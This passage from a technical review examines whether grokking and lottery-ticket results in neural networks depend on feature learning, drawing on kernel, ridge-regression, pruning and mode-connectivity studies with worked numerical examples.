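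For one hidden unit, let u, v and w be its weights for the first input, the second input and the answers. Write u_k, v_k and w_k for the strength of frequency k in each. When the weights are small and the waves line up, the leading terms of gradient flow are roughly

du_k/dt = C v_k w_k − λu_k,

with similar equations for v_k and w_k. Here C is a positive constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. No other frequency appears in the equation. A wave in u can grow only if v and w contain the same frequency, which is the matching that the algorithm needs.

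If all three strengths equal z, the equation becomes dz/dt = z(Cz − λ). The wave grows if z is above λ/C and decays if z is below it. The random initial weights therefore determine which frequencies survive in each unit.

Wang and colleagues randomised 10 per cent of the training labels and varied the weight decay, λ. Without weight decay, the network fitted all the training labels and scored 0 per cent on the test. With λ = 0.0001, it still fitted the corrupted labels but also generalised. With λ = 0.0005, it generalised without fitting the corrupted labels, and with λ = 0.001 it failed to converge. They also report that their method correctly predicted the frequencies for another operation, XOR. But the derivation assumes small weights, while lazy training often starts with large ones, so the derivation is better at explaining which features grow than at explaining a long delay before generalisation.

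Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, includes the early fit. In his account, the output layer first fits the labels using random hidden features. The small error that weight decay leaves then sends information about the labels back to the hidden layer. Each hidden unit then changes its weights to increase

E = ½[(S₁ − S̄)² + (S₂ − S̄)² + …],

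where S_c is the unit's total output over all pairs with answer c, and S̄ is the average of these totals. E is large when the unit responds differently to different answers.

For a linear unit, E is always zero, because each number appears equally often with every answer. Tian proves that for squared units and an odd modulus M, every local maximum of E is a wave of a single frequency, provided the data contain the whole table and the weight vector has a fixed length.

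The peaks remain if the training set is a random sample of on the order of M log M pairs from the M² in the table, so the required share of the table falls roughly as (log M)/M. Increasing the modulus from 71 to 211 should cut that share by more than half. The proof doesn't determine the constant factor, but the boundary between memorising and generalising followed this scaling in Tian's experiments.

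His theory also suggests that setting the output weights to zero at the start speeds up feature learning, because it removes noise from the first gradients that reach the hidden layer. It did so at moduli of 41, 89 and 127. In deeper networks with little data, it cut the time needed from 1,000 epochs to as few as 100.

The learning rate can determine which features a network learns. Tian's networks, trained on 20 per cent of the table modulo 127, learned waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005, they learned features that had a much higher E and did not generalise.

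### Looking for hidden progress in a language model

A language model learns many skills at once, so delays in individual skills might not show up in its average performance. Mallinar and colleagues saw a small version of this when they trained one RFM on both a + b and a² + b² modulo 61, and its test accuracy rose in two separate jumps.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for similar delays in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten checkpoints on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends its input to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Li and colleagues tracked which experts each text used. After the training loss on a group of texts had levelled off, different texts took more similar routes through the experts, and the choice of experts became more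 consistent from one layer to the next.

The evidence that these changes produce delayed generalisation is weaker. Training used most texts only about once, so a low and stable loss on a text doesn't mean the model had memorised it through repetition. Li and colleagues also grouped training texts by when their loss settled, and test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. This grouping partly produces the sharp rise in accuracy within each group of questions, and the length of the delay depends on how they paired questions with texts.

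The two routing measures had correlations with test accuracy of at least 0.92 in absolute value in all four domains. But Li and colleagues calculated these correlations from at most ten checkpoints, all after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Any two quantities with steady trends would correlate strongly over such a period. On specialist knowledge, a moving average of the training loss had the same rank correlation with accuracy as routing consistency did, 0.95, even though a positive correlation with loss implies that accuracy improves as the loss gets worse.

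Routing also shows which experts process a text, but not which features they compute. A better test of hidden progress would measure routing while accuracy is still flat and use the measurements to predict which domain will improve next.

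## Can a model grok without learning features?

A model with fixed features can grok. One example is the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the correct output is always zero, the only training input is (1, 0), and both weights start at 1. Gradient descent minimises half the squared error plus weight decay, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001.

The model's output on the training input is w₁, and each step multiplies w₁ by 1 − 0.1 − 0.0001 = 0.8999, so the squared training error falls to 1 per cent of its starting value in about 22 steps. The second coordinate of the training input is zero, so only weight decay changes w₂, multiplying it by 0.9999 at each step. The squared error on the unseen input (0, 1) therefore takes about 23,000 steps to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value.

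The features are x₁ and x₂ throughout training. The NTK is x·x′ for any weights, so the kernel distance stays exactly zero.

### A proof for ridge regression

Xu and colleagues prove that the same delay occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Their model is θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features, and it has more features than training examples. The gradient of the training error is a combination of the examples' feature vectors, so it changes only the part of θ in the span of those vectors. Only weight decay shrinks the rest of θ, which after t steps is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. When λ is small, the model fits the training examples long before the rest of θ has shrunk.

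Weight decay does not guarantee that a model eventually generalizes. It leads to the right answer in the two-weight model only because the right value of w₂ is zero. If the rule were f(x) = x₂, the model would end with w₂ = 0 and never learn it. Xu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring enough examples that any model with small weights that fits them must also do well on new inputs. If the feature vectors have length at most b and the true weights are θ*, the number of examples needed to bring the test error below ε is of order b⁴‖θ*‖⁴/ε². The theorem covers any rule that is linear in the features. With high probability, the model fits the examples early, its test error stays above a chosen level for a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), and the error eventually falls below ε.

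Weight decay removes the model's random initial weights in the unseen directions, without adding any information about those directions. Xu and colleagues note that, for small λ, the final solution is the one that training from zero would reach without weight decay. In the two-weight model, starting w₂ at zero removes the delay entirely.

Their main experiments used 100 examples, 1,000 Gaussian features, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Their bounds implied that the model would fit the training data before about step 1,500 and generalise well only after about step 12,000, and the measured times followed the predicted trends. But they counted any squared test error below 0.01 as good generalisation, and the rule's outputs had a mean square of only 0.001, so a model that always answered zero would have passed. These runs therefore measure how long weight decay takes to erase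 the starting weights, and provide little evidence about learning a rule.

Xu and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network with its hidden layer frozen at random values. It had 10,000 hidden units and learned to imitate a single ReLU unit from 100 examples. Its test loss fell well after its training loss, and a smaller weight decay lengthened this delay. This is the frozen-feature control that the star experiment lacked, but on a different task.

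Unlike grokking in classifiers, this kind has no real plateau in test loss. In the two-weight model, the squared error on the unseen input has fallen to 37 per cent by step 5,000 and to 14 per cent by step 10,000. A plateau appears if a prediction counts as correct only when its squared error is below some small threshold. When Xu and colleagues scored ridge regression this way, they found the familiar flat stretch and late rise in accuracy.

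### Delays without weight decay

Fixed-feature models can also grok without weight decay, if the training data constrain some directions only weakly. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear "student" to copy a linear "teacher" on N examples with d independent Gaussian inputs. Write D for the difference between the two models' weights. The training and test losses are

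L_train = DᵀΣD and L_test = DᵀD,

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the training examples. If Σ has an eigenvalue of 0.003 in some direction, an error there counts for 0.3 per cent as much in training as in testing. Gradient descent also corrects it slowly, because the gradient contains the same factor of 0.003.

Such weak directions are common when d is close to N. Late in training at d/N = 0.9, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss, although both fall at the same rate. The training loss therefore crosses any given threshold much earlier. With a learning rate of 0.01, an approximate formula from Levi and colleagues gives a delay of about 40 steps at d/N = 0.1, 700 at 0.5 and 56,000 at 0.9. Above d/N = 1, some directions have no training data and the student never fully copies the teacher.

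Levi and colleagues call the jump in accuracy an artefact. Accuracy in their model is the share of predictions with an error below a threshold, and nothing in the training changes when the loss crosses it. Their explanation is right for their model, but it doesn't apply to every case of grokking, because the RFMs trained on modular arithmetic had a flat test loss as well as a flat test accuracy.

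A classifier can be slow to generalize for a different reason. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, studied logistic regression, a linear classifier, on data in which one coordinate gives the class and d others contain only noise. Let b be the weight on the informative coordinate and ‖S‖ the overall size of the weights on the noise. When the noise is five times as large as the signal, as in their experiments, accuracy on new data reaches 90 per cent only when b is about 6.4 times ‖S‖.

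If d/N is above ½ and the dataset is large, the noise coordinates alone can almost surely separate the two classes in the training set. Both b and ‖S‖ then grow without limit, and test accuracy never reaches 100 per cent. Below ½, the noise can't separate the classes, so ‖S‖ levels off while b keeps growing, and test accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Just below ½, however, ‖S‖ levels off at a very large value, and b grows only with the logarithm of training time, so test accuracy can take arbitrarily long to approach 100 per cent. In runs with 40,000 examples, Beck and colleagues saw a marked delay only as d/N approached ½ from below.

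They conjecture that grokking in general occurs near such a critical point, where the data can only just, or not quite, support a memorised solution. This agrees with the narrow range of dataset sizes in which Power and colleagues saw the longest delays. But the conjecture only addresses when grokking occurs, and a network near such a point could move from memorising to generalising by changing its features or by changing only its output weights.

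Miller and colleagues report grokking in Gaussian processes, which are Bayesian kernel models that assign probabilities to whole functions. The delay in generalization appeared while they were tuning the model's hyperparameters, which usually set the shape of the kernel, such as how quickly similarity falls with distance. This case therefore shows grokking outside neural networks, but it isn't a clean example of grokking with fixed features. They also widened the gap between training and test performance by adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs, a technique they call concealment. They explain grokking in all these models as a search guided by both error and complexity.

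### Fixed features that fail without a delay

A model with many fixed features and some weight decay will not necessarily grok. *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) gave a linear model the wave features that networks learn for modular arithmetic. The task was to compute a − b modulo 97, with 3,763 of the 9,409 pairs used for training and a weight decay of 0.01. The features were waves in a and b at every combination of frequencies up to a limit, and one of them was exactly the wave that solves the task. Raising the limit added only irrelevant waves.

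| Independent wave features | Features per training pair | Best held-out accuracy (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,369 | 0.36 | 99.9 |
| 1,849 | 0.49 | 99.2 |
| 2,401 | 0.64 | 91.2 |
| 3,249 | 0.86 | 50.6 |
| 4,225 | 1.12 | 18.5 |
| 6,561 | 1.74 | 6.6 |

When Kam and colleagues switched off all but 1,089 features in the 4,225-feature model, keeping the useful one, accuracy returned to 100 per cent. Having the right feature is therefore not enough if the model also has thousands of irrelevant ones.

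More training can't fix the failures, because the solution it converges to is wrong. The waves are independent over the whole table but overlap on a sample, and part of the useful wave gets mixed into directions that the sample represents weakly. In a direction with strength μ, weight decay permanently leaves a fraction (λ/(μ + λ))² of the squared error. With λ = 0.01, that fraction is 0.01 per cent at μ = 1, 25 per cent at μ = 0.01 and 83 per cent at μ = 0.001.

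Kam and colleagues conclude that structured features lead to immediate success or collapse, never to a delay. Their evidence that a delay never occurs is weaker, because they counted one only if accuracy reached 99 per cent. In one run with 2,401 features, held-out accuracy levelled off later than training accuracy, reaching its maximum of 91 per cent at around step 10,000. A 90 per cent threshold might have counted this as a short delay. They also used only one weight decay value, three random seeds and a target made of a single wave, and they expect the delay to return as weight decay approaches zero.

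The experiment almost certainly has too few examples for the ridge theorem to apply, so it isn't quite a test of the theorem with only the type of feature changed, although they present it that way. The number of examples the theorem requires grows as the square of the number of these features, and 4,225 squared is about 18 million. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but the experiment has only 3,763 pairs. The two results are compatible because weight decay produces late success only if it ends at a good solution.

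### What the rival accounts explain

Several accounts of grokking in networks leave out feature learning. Some would replace it as an explanation, while others describe what triggers or delays it.

Liu and colleagues' weight-norm account is the closest to the linear cases. They found that training loss is low at every norm above a certain size, while test loss is low only in a middle range. A network with large initial weights can therefore fit its data at once, but its test loss stays high until weight decay brings the norm down into that range. This fully explains grokking in the two-weight model, where it is a real alternative to feature learning. Levi and colleagues find a similar effect of initial scale in their linear student, where larger starting weights act like a stricter accuracy threshold.

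For a classifier made of ReLU layers without biases, the weight norm can't fully explain grokking. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales every output by a common positive factor, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. Test accuracy can rise only if some weights change relative to others. A falling norm may accompany that change or help to drive it, but a full explanation must also cover which weights change and why the new ones generalise. Kumar and colleagues also observed grokking without a falling norm, in runs without weight decay.

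Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, reach the same conclusion by changing the penalty. They replaced weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, with either the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values), which favours sparse solutions, or the nuclear norm, which favours low-rank matrices. A network trained on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 97 grokked with either penalty, and weaker penalties delayed generalisation for longer. With the ℓ₁ penalty, the Euclidean norm of the weights rose even though the network generalised.

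A small regression shows how this can happen. Suppose the rule is y = x₁, so the true weights are (1, 0), and the only training example is the input (2, 1) with label 2. Starting from zero, gradient descent first reaches (0.8, 0.4), which fits the example with the smallest possible Euclidean norm but gets other inputs wrong. Weight decay keeps the weights near that point, because moving to (1, 0) would raise the sum of squares from 0.8 to 1. A weak ℓ₁ penalty instead moves them along the line of perfect fits towards (1, 0), where the sum of absolute weights falls from 1.2 to 1. With learning rate α and penalty strength β, this takes about 1/(αβ) steps.

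Notsawo and colleagues prove that this timescale holds for a broad class of penalties, provided the training loss is steep enough near the starting weights. After the early fit, the penalty approaches its lowest value in a time proportional to 1/(αβ). Whether test error falls at the same time depends on whether the penalty favours the right kind of solution. In their account, the penalty drives the late changes, and it can act on fixed features, as in the regression above, or on learned ones. They also found that deep linear networks can recover sparse or low-rank rules with no explicit penalty. The kernel of such a network changes during training, so feature learning may be taking the place of the penalty there.

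Circuit efficiency explains why weight decay would favour one solution over another. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. According to Pracher and colleagues' summary, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) attributes grokking to competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The more efficient circuit produces the same scores with smaller weights. For example, suppose a memorising unit adds 1 to the correct score for each unit of weight and a generalising unit adds 2. To reach a score of 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights, the memorising unit needs a weight of 0.2 and the generalising unit 0.4, so 80 per cent of the score comes from the generalising unit.

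The units don't have to change in this example. If both circuits are present from the start, weight decay can transfer the score from one to the other in a model with fixed features. If the generalising circuit has to form during training, as the wave features did in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, feature learning builds it and efficiency explains why weight decay favours it. The accounts then differ only on which step takes up most of the delay.

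The efficiency account also predicts that a network that has grokked should return to memorising if training continues on a small enough dataset. This is because memorising requires larger weights as the number of examples grows, whereas a general rule needs weights of about the same size for any number. Varma and colleagues observed this return to memorising and named it ungrokking. The claim that networks generalise once they have learned features would not alone have predicted it.

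Some networks fail to grok because of numerical errors in the softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Xu and colleagues report that Prieto and colleagues showed in 2025 that rounding errors in the softmax stop networks from grokking without regularisation. If there are two possible answers and the correct one scores 17 higher, the other's probability is about 0.00000004. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding that to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss is zero and the gradient for the correct answer's score vanishes.

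This describes how late training can stall, so it doesn't compete with feature learning. Weight decay can prevent the stall by keeping the scores small. Finding no grokking without weight decay therefore isn't enough to conclude that weight decay builds the general solution, because it may only keep the gradients from disappearing. Rounding isn't the cause in every case, since the linear models above grok with the squared loss, which has no softmax.

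### Why the length of the delay can't decide

Those who explain grokking by feature learning can reasonably reply that the linear cases prove only that grokking can happen without it, not that networks grok in the same way. A linear model given the numbers a and b as separate symbols cannot learn modular addition, however long it trains, because its score for each answer is one term that depends on a plus another that depends on b. It would need features that combine the two. Xu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They also studied a two-layer network with a target of zero and found it hard even to prove that poor generalisation would last, because each hidden unit may stay close to its starting weights while many small changes together bring the network's output to zero.

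Pracher and colleagues defend a feature-learning account, but they accept that the scaling of the delay doesn't support it over rival accounts. Once a model has almost fitted its training data, weight decay determines how fast the weights change. Each step changes them by an amount proportional to ηλ, so a change of a given size takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). The slowly changing quantity is w₂ in the two-weight model and the strength of a useful NTK direction in Pracher and colleagues' theory. The scaling is the same in both cases, so it is evidence that weight decay drives the late change, but it can't be used to determine which quantity is changing.

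Experiments on networks have the same limitation. When Xu and colleagues trained both layers of a ReLU network to output zero, the time to generalise depended on weight decay and initial scale much as it does in ridge regression. The hidden features could change during training, but we can't tell from the timing whether they did.

Measuring the kernel is more informative, and Pracher and colleagues normalised theirs so that shrinkage alone wouldn't count as change. But a change in the kernel may still be irrelevant to the task or too small to matter.

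A better measurement would test how well each kernel can generalise. The experimenter would save the network at several points in training, compute the NTK at each point, and solve kernel regression with that kernel on the training data. Solving the regression directly skips the slow removal of the starting weights. In the two-weight model, regression with the initial kernel gives w₂ = 0 and perfect test performance, so the features were good enough from the start. If a network's initial kernel generalises poorly and its later kernels do steadily better, the features are improving. If this improvement comes before the network's own test accuracy rises, it could also give advance warning of that rise.

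The initial kernel is known to be inadequate for some tasks. In Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task, networks that stayed lazy ended with a poor test loss, so removing the starting weights would not have been enough. Their result for the handwritten-digit network is less clear. Shrinking the output scale α removed the delay there, but it can also remove the delay in a linear model. If the two-weight model's output is α(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), the squared error on the unseen input starts at α². With α = 0.1, it starts at 0.01, so weight decay has almost nothing to remove. Subtracting the network's initial output before changing α would resolve this ambiguity. Kernel regression with the initial NTK would also resolve it. If that regression classified new digits well, the network's long delay would mostly be the time taken to erase its starting weights.

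## What does a winning lottery ticket keep from the original network?

Lottery tickets raise the question of what a network already has at or near the start of training, whereas grokking is about changes late in training. The pixel-pruning experiment on CelebA couldn't answer this question because Radhakrishnan and colleagues retrained from new random weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) tested whether the starting values matter by resetting each surviving weight to its own starting value.

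### Train, prune, reset, repeat

The procedure, known as iterative magnitude pruning, works as follows.

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Of the weights that remain, permanently set to zero the 20 per cent with the smallest absolute values.
4. Return the survivors to their saved values and go back to step 2.

The mask is the list of which weights survive. Suppose a network has five weights that start at (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, −0.5) and end at (0.9, −0.6, 0.7, 0.05, −0.8). Step 3 removes the fourth weight because it ends with the smallest magnitude, although it started with the second largest. Step 4 resets the others to their starting values, which gives (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.5). The ticket therefore keeps the initial values of the surviving weights, but its mask depends on the trained weights.

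Each round of pruning keeps 80 per cent of the remaining weights, so 0.8ⁿ of the original weights are left after n rounds. That is 51 per cent after three rounds, 21 after seven, 10.7 after ten and 3.5 after fifteen. A ten-round ticket takes ten complete training runs to find and an eleventh to train.

Frankle and Carbin first used LeNet, a small fully connected network with 266,000 weights, on the MNIST digits. With 21 per cent of the weights left, the network reached its lowest validation loss 38 per cent sooner than the full network. With 13.5 per cent left, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher. Speed and accuracy did not both return to the full network's level until 3.6 per cent of the weights were left.

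The control networks kept each ticket's mask but started from new random weights. They began to lose accuracy when 21.1 per cent of the weights remained, whereas the tickets did not until only 2.9 per cent remained. At 21 per cent, the ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. Both fitted the training data perfectly, so the original starting weights had helped the ticket to generalise.

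Three small convolutional networks showed larger gains on CIFAR-10, peaking at 3.3 to 3.5 points. In two of them, the masks with new random weights also maintained or improved accuracy at moderate pruning. The mask can therefore be useful by itself, but at high sparsity it also needs something from the original weights.

### Why larger networks need a later starting point

The procedure fails on larger networks trained in the standard way. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned a ResNet-20 to 16.8 per cent of its weights and reset the remaining weights to their initial values. The pruned network scored about 88.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.7 for the full network. A randomly pruned network scored 88.6, and a network with the original mask but new random weights scored 88.8, so neither the mask nor the initial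 weights had helped.

To remedy this, they saved the full network's weights slightly later, after k training steps, and from then on reset the surviving weights to those values. This is called rewinding. Because the resulting subnetwork no longer starts from the original initialisation, Frankle and colleagues call it "matching" rather than "winning" if it equals the full network's accuracy.

To find out why rewinding helps, researchers made two copies of a network at training step k and trained them on the same data in different random orders. They then measured the error at points along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error doesn't rise along this line, the two solutions are linearly mode connected.

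Two good solutions are not always connected in this way. The network f(x) = abx computes f(x) = x when a = b = 1 and also when a = b = −1. Halfway between these solutions, a and b are both zero, so the output is zero for every x. The error is therefore higher there than at either solution, and researchers call the height of this rise an error barrier.

Frankle and colleagues call a network stable if the barrier between its two copies is below 2 percentage points. LeNet is stable from the first step. The larger networks become stable only after some training, and most of their pruned versions become stable earlier than the full networks.

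| Network and dataset | Full network stable from | Pruned network stable from |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | step 500 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | epoch 5 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | epoch 6 |

At these high sparsities, the pruned networks began to match the full network's accuracy at about the rewinding step where they became stable. Except in LeNet, networks with random masks or new random weights neither became stable nor matched the full network's accuracy, however late the rewinding step. The two steps match less closely at milder sparsities. In ResNet-20, they coincide only when between 51.2 and 13.4 per cent of the weights remain.

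The early failures may have occurred because the order of the data can send the same network to unconnected solutions, and a mask made from one solution may be of little use in reaching another. A lower learning rate also made the pruned ResNet-20 stable from step 0, and its tickets then worked without rewinding, but the full network's accuracy also fell, to 88.8 per cent.

### Do tickets start to work when the kernel changes?

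Early training is also when a network's features change fastest. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the NTK and the error barrier in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The barrier nearly disappeared within two to three epochs. The NTK changed rapidly until then, and slowly and steadily afterwards.

The early changes were useful. Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, which kept the NTK fixed for the rest of training. Starting the linear phase after three or four epochs instead of at initialisation cut the test error by at least a factor of three. The kernel still needed 30 to 90 epochs of normal training to match the fully trained network.

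Frankle and colleagues used batches of 128 images, so one pass through the 50,000 training images takes about 391 steps. Their pruned ResNet-20 worked when rewound to its weights from step 500, or about epoch 1.3. The kernel is still changing rapidly at that point and does not become good enough to replace the network until much later. If rewinding helps because it preserves early features, those features are still far from finished at step 500.

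The coincidence is weak evidence that feature learning makes tickets work. Fort and colleagues measured full networks, not pruned ones, and the pruned ResNet-50 becomes stable 13 epochs before the full one. Many other things change in the first epochs, including the size of the weights and how sensitive training is to data order. LeNet and the ResNet-20 with a low learning rate have tickets whose surviving weights have had no training, so tickets don't always need training before the rewinding step.

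A more informative experiment would be to hold the NTK close to its initial value for the first 500 steps while still reducing the training loss, then rewind to step 500. If tickets worked equally well, they would not have needed the early feature learning.

### Is it the signs?

Drawing new random weights changes both their sizes and their signs, and if the distribution is symmetric, about half the signs will differ from the originals. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested the effects of size and sign separately. They kept the masks of small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and replaced the surviving weights with new random values, with the original values in shuffled order, or with a constant of random sign. None of these versions trained as well as the winning ticket. All three improved when each new value had the same sign as the weight it replaced,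 and constants with the original signs generally did as well as the original values.

In a single unit a·max(0, bx) with positive inputs x, the initial sign of b can matter more than its size. If b is positive, training can adjust it whether it starts at 0.1 or 1. If b is negative, the unit outputs zero and receives no gradient, so it stays off. A full network usually has other units that can take its place, but a heavily pruned one may not.

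Preserving the signs of the weights also preserves much of their direction as a vector. If the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, giving them all the same size but keeping their signs produces a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 to the original. Drawing new random sizes and keeping the signs gives about 0.64, and drawing entirely new weights gives about zero. Surviving weights aren't exactly normal, but the comparison suggests that the sign experiment kept the network fairly close to its starting point.

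The result doesn't carry over easily to larger networks. *Find a Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) cites later work by Frankle's group in which a ticket's signs and mask did worse without its original weight sizes. The paper traces the failure to normalisation layers, which rescale the activity inside a network. The scaling parameters in these layers start at 1 and almost always stay positive, so keeping only their signs loses what they learned.

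Oh and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-100 with about 9 per cent of its parameters left. When they kept all the signs but reset the sizes, a high error barrier separated the new network from the old one. When they reset all the sizes except those of the normalisation parameters, retraining led to a solution with only a low barrier between it and the old one. They then changed the original training so that the network also tolerated having its normalisation parameters reset. With the mask and signs from this network, they could start from any random weight sizes and come close to the full network's accuracy.

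However, Oh and colleagues used signs from the end of training, whereas Zhou and colleagues used signs from the beginning. Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows that a small network's random starting signs can be enough for it to train well after pruning. Oh and colleagues' shows that trained signs can pass on what a network has learned. The two results support different accounts of what a ticket keeps, because random signs can't record learned features, while trained signs may well do so.

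In small models whose features researchers can read directly, *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) treats a ticket as a mask and the initial values of the weights it keeps, not just the mask.

### Does the ticket return to the same solution?

A ticket might work because training leads it back to the pruned solution that supplied its mask. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, compared tickets with networks that had the same mask but new random weights. In a ResNet-50 with 80 per cent of its weights removed, the trained tickets ended at an average distance of 39 from the pruned solution, compared with 216 for the networks with new weights. There was no error barrier on a straight line between the trained tickets and the pruned solution, but there was one for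 the networks with new weights.

They also checked whether the networks made the same predictions on ImageNet.

| ResNet-50 networks | Average accuracy (%) | Disagreement with the pruned solution (%) | Accuracy of five combined (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tickets | 75.7 | 9.4 | 76.3 |
| Same mask, new random weights | 71.2 | 20.3 | 74.1 |
| Pruned from independently trained networks | 75.7 | 16.2 | 77.8 |

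Less accurate networks tend to disagree more with any accurate one, so the last row is the fairest comparison. The independently pruned networks were as accurate as the tickets but disagreed with the pruned solution far more often. Combining five of them added 2.2 points of accuracy, while combining five tickets added only 0.5, because the tickets had mostly learned the same thing. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets relearn the pruned solution.

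This is the best-supported answer, but Evci and colleagues removed weights gradually during a single training run instead of training and resetting in rounds, as is usual. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examined the usual procedure round by round. At higher sparsities, it found no error barrier between the solutions of successive rounds when both matched the full network's accuracy, but found one otherwise. In ResNet-20, rewinding to step 2,000 produced solutions that were connected and matched the full network's accuracy, while rewinding to step 0 or 250 produced solutions that were neither connected nor matched the full network's accuracy.

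On ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found barriers between the earliest and the sparsest matching solutions, even though each solution was connected to the next. The full network may not be connected to the first pruned one either. A very sparse ticket can therefore inherit its solution from the previous pruning round without sharing the full network's solution.

The exact weights at the rewinding step matter less than the region they lie in. Removing another 20 per cent of the weights moves the starting point. When Paul and colleagues moved it the same distance in a random direction, training still reached a connected solution, as long as they had rewound to a late enough step. This fits the sign experiments, since keeping the signs may be one way to stay in the region from which training returns to the old solution.

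The shape of that region also explains why the procedure takes many rounds. Suppose D weights remain and pruning moves them a distance R from the current solution. Let rᵢ be how far the weights can move in direction i before the error rises by more than a tolerance ε. If the error has curvature λᵢ in that direction, then rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ). Paul and colleagues estimate that a random set of surviving weights can still reach a good solution only if their number exceeds

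D − Σᵢ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²).

If all the rᵢ equal r, the largest share that can be pruned in one round is r²/(R² + r²). With R = 2r, this is 20 per cent. If the curvature is four times as large, r halves, and for the same R the limit falls to about 6 per cent. Measured curvature increases as pruning proceeds, so later rounds can prune a smaller share.

The formula was good at predicting when random pruning would fail. Pruning the smallest weights did slightly better, because those weights tend to lie in flatter directions. Retraining then produces a new set of small weights to prune in the next round. In one network on CIFAR-100, choosing a separate pruning fraction for each round cut the number of rounds from 11 to 7.

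These experiments don't measure features directly, because they don't compare the networks' hidden layers. Two networks that make similar predictions and have no barrier between them probably compute similar things inside. The experiments also don't show how the full network found a good solution, and feature learning could still explain most of that.

### Subnetworks that need no weight training

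A pruned network can sometimes perform well with its weights still at their random starting values. Zhou and colleagues found this when they applied masks from trained networks to untrained ones. On MNIST, where guessing gives about 10 per cent accuracy, a mask that kept the largest trained weights raised accuracy to nearly 40 per cent. A mask that kept only large weights whose sign had not changed during training raised it to about 80 per cent.

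They explain this by saying that masking is a form of training. If training was shrinking a weight, setting it to zero moves it in the same direction. To test this, they froze each pruned weight at zero if it had moved towards zero during training, and at its initial value otherwise. The resulting tickets did as well as ordinary ones after light pruning and better after heavy pruning. Reversing the rule produced worse tickets.

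Zhou and colleagues then fixed all the weights and used gradient descent to learn the mask. The best version also rescaled each layer to make up for the missing weights.

| Network | Mask from trained weights (%) | Learned mask (%) | Learned mask, rescaled (%) | Trained weights (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| Two convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
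| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

The masked figures are the best test results over a range of pruning levels, which biases them slightly upward. Some learned masks removed as little as 7 per cent of the weights, so good accuracy didn't always come with high sparsity.

*A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method by Ramanujan and colleagues that gives every connection a score, trains the scores, and keeps the connections that score highest. Researchers call a subnetwork a strong lottery ticket if it performs well without having its weights trained, whereas an ordinary ticket only has to train well.

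Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that strong tickets exist. For any target network with bounded weights, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork with roughly the same accuracy. Their proof required a random network far larger than the target, but later proofs require one larger by only a logarithmic factor.

A small surplus of random weights is enough because some subset of them will probably add up to nearly the target weight. For example, if the target is 0.5 and the random weights are 0.9, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, keeping the first and last gives 0.5. Ten random weights have 1,024 possible subsets, and each extra weight doubles that number, so the best sum quickly gets close to the target. The proofs establish that a good subnetwork exists, but finding it still requires labelled data.

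Whether choosing a mask counts as feature learning depends on what the mask removes. For example, a network might have a hidden unit max(0, b·x) with b = (0.6, 0.8). Removing the whole unit leaves every other unit unchanged, so in a two-layer network, a mask that removes only whole units just reweights fixed features. Removing only the second entry of b changes the feature itself, even though the remaining weight keeps its value. The unit becomes max(0, 0.6x₁), which no longer depends on x₂, and its contribution to the first layer's NFM changes from a matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64) to one whose only non-zero entry is 0.36.

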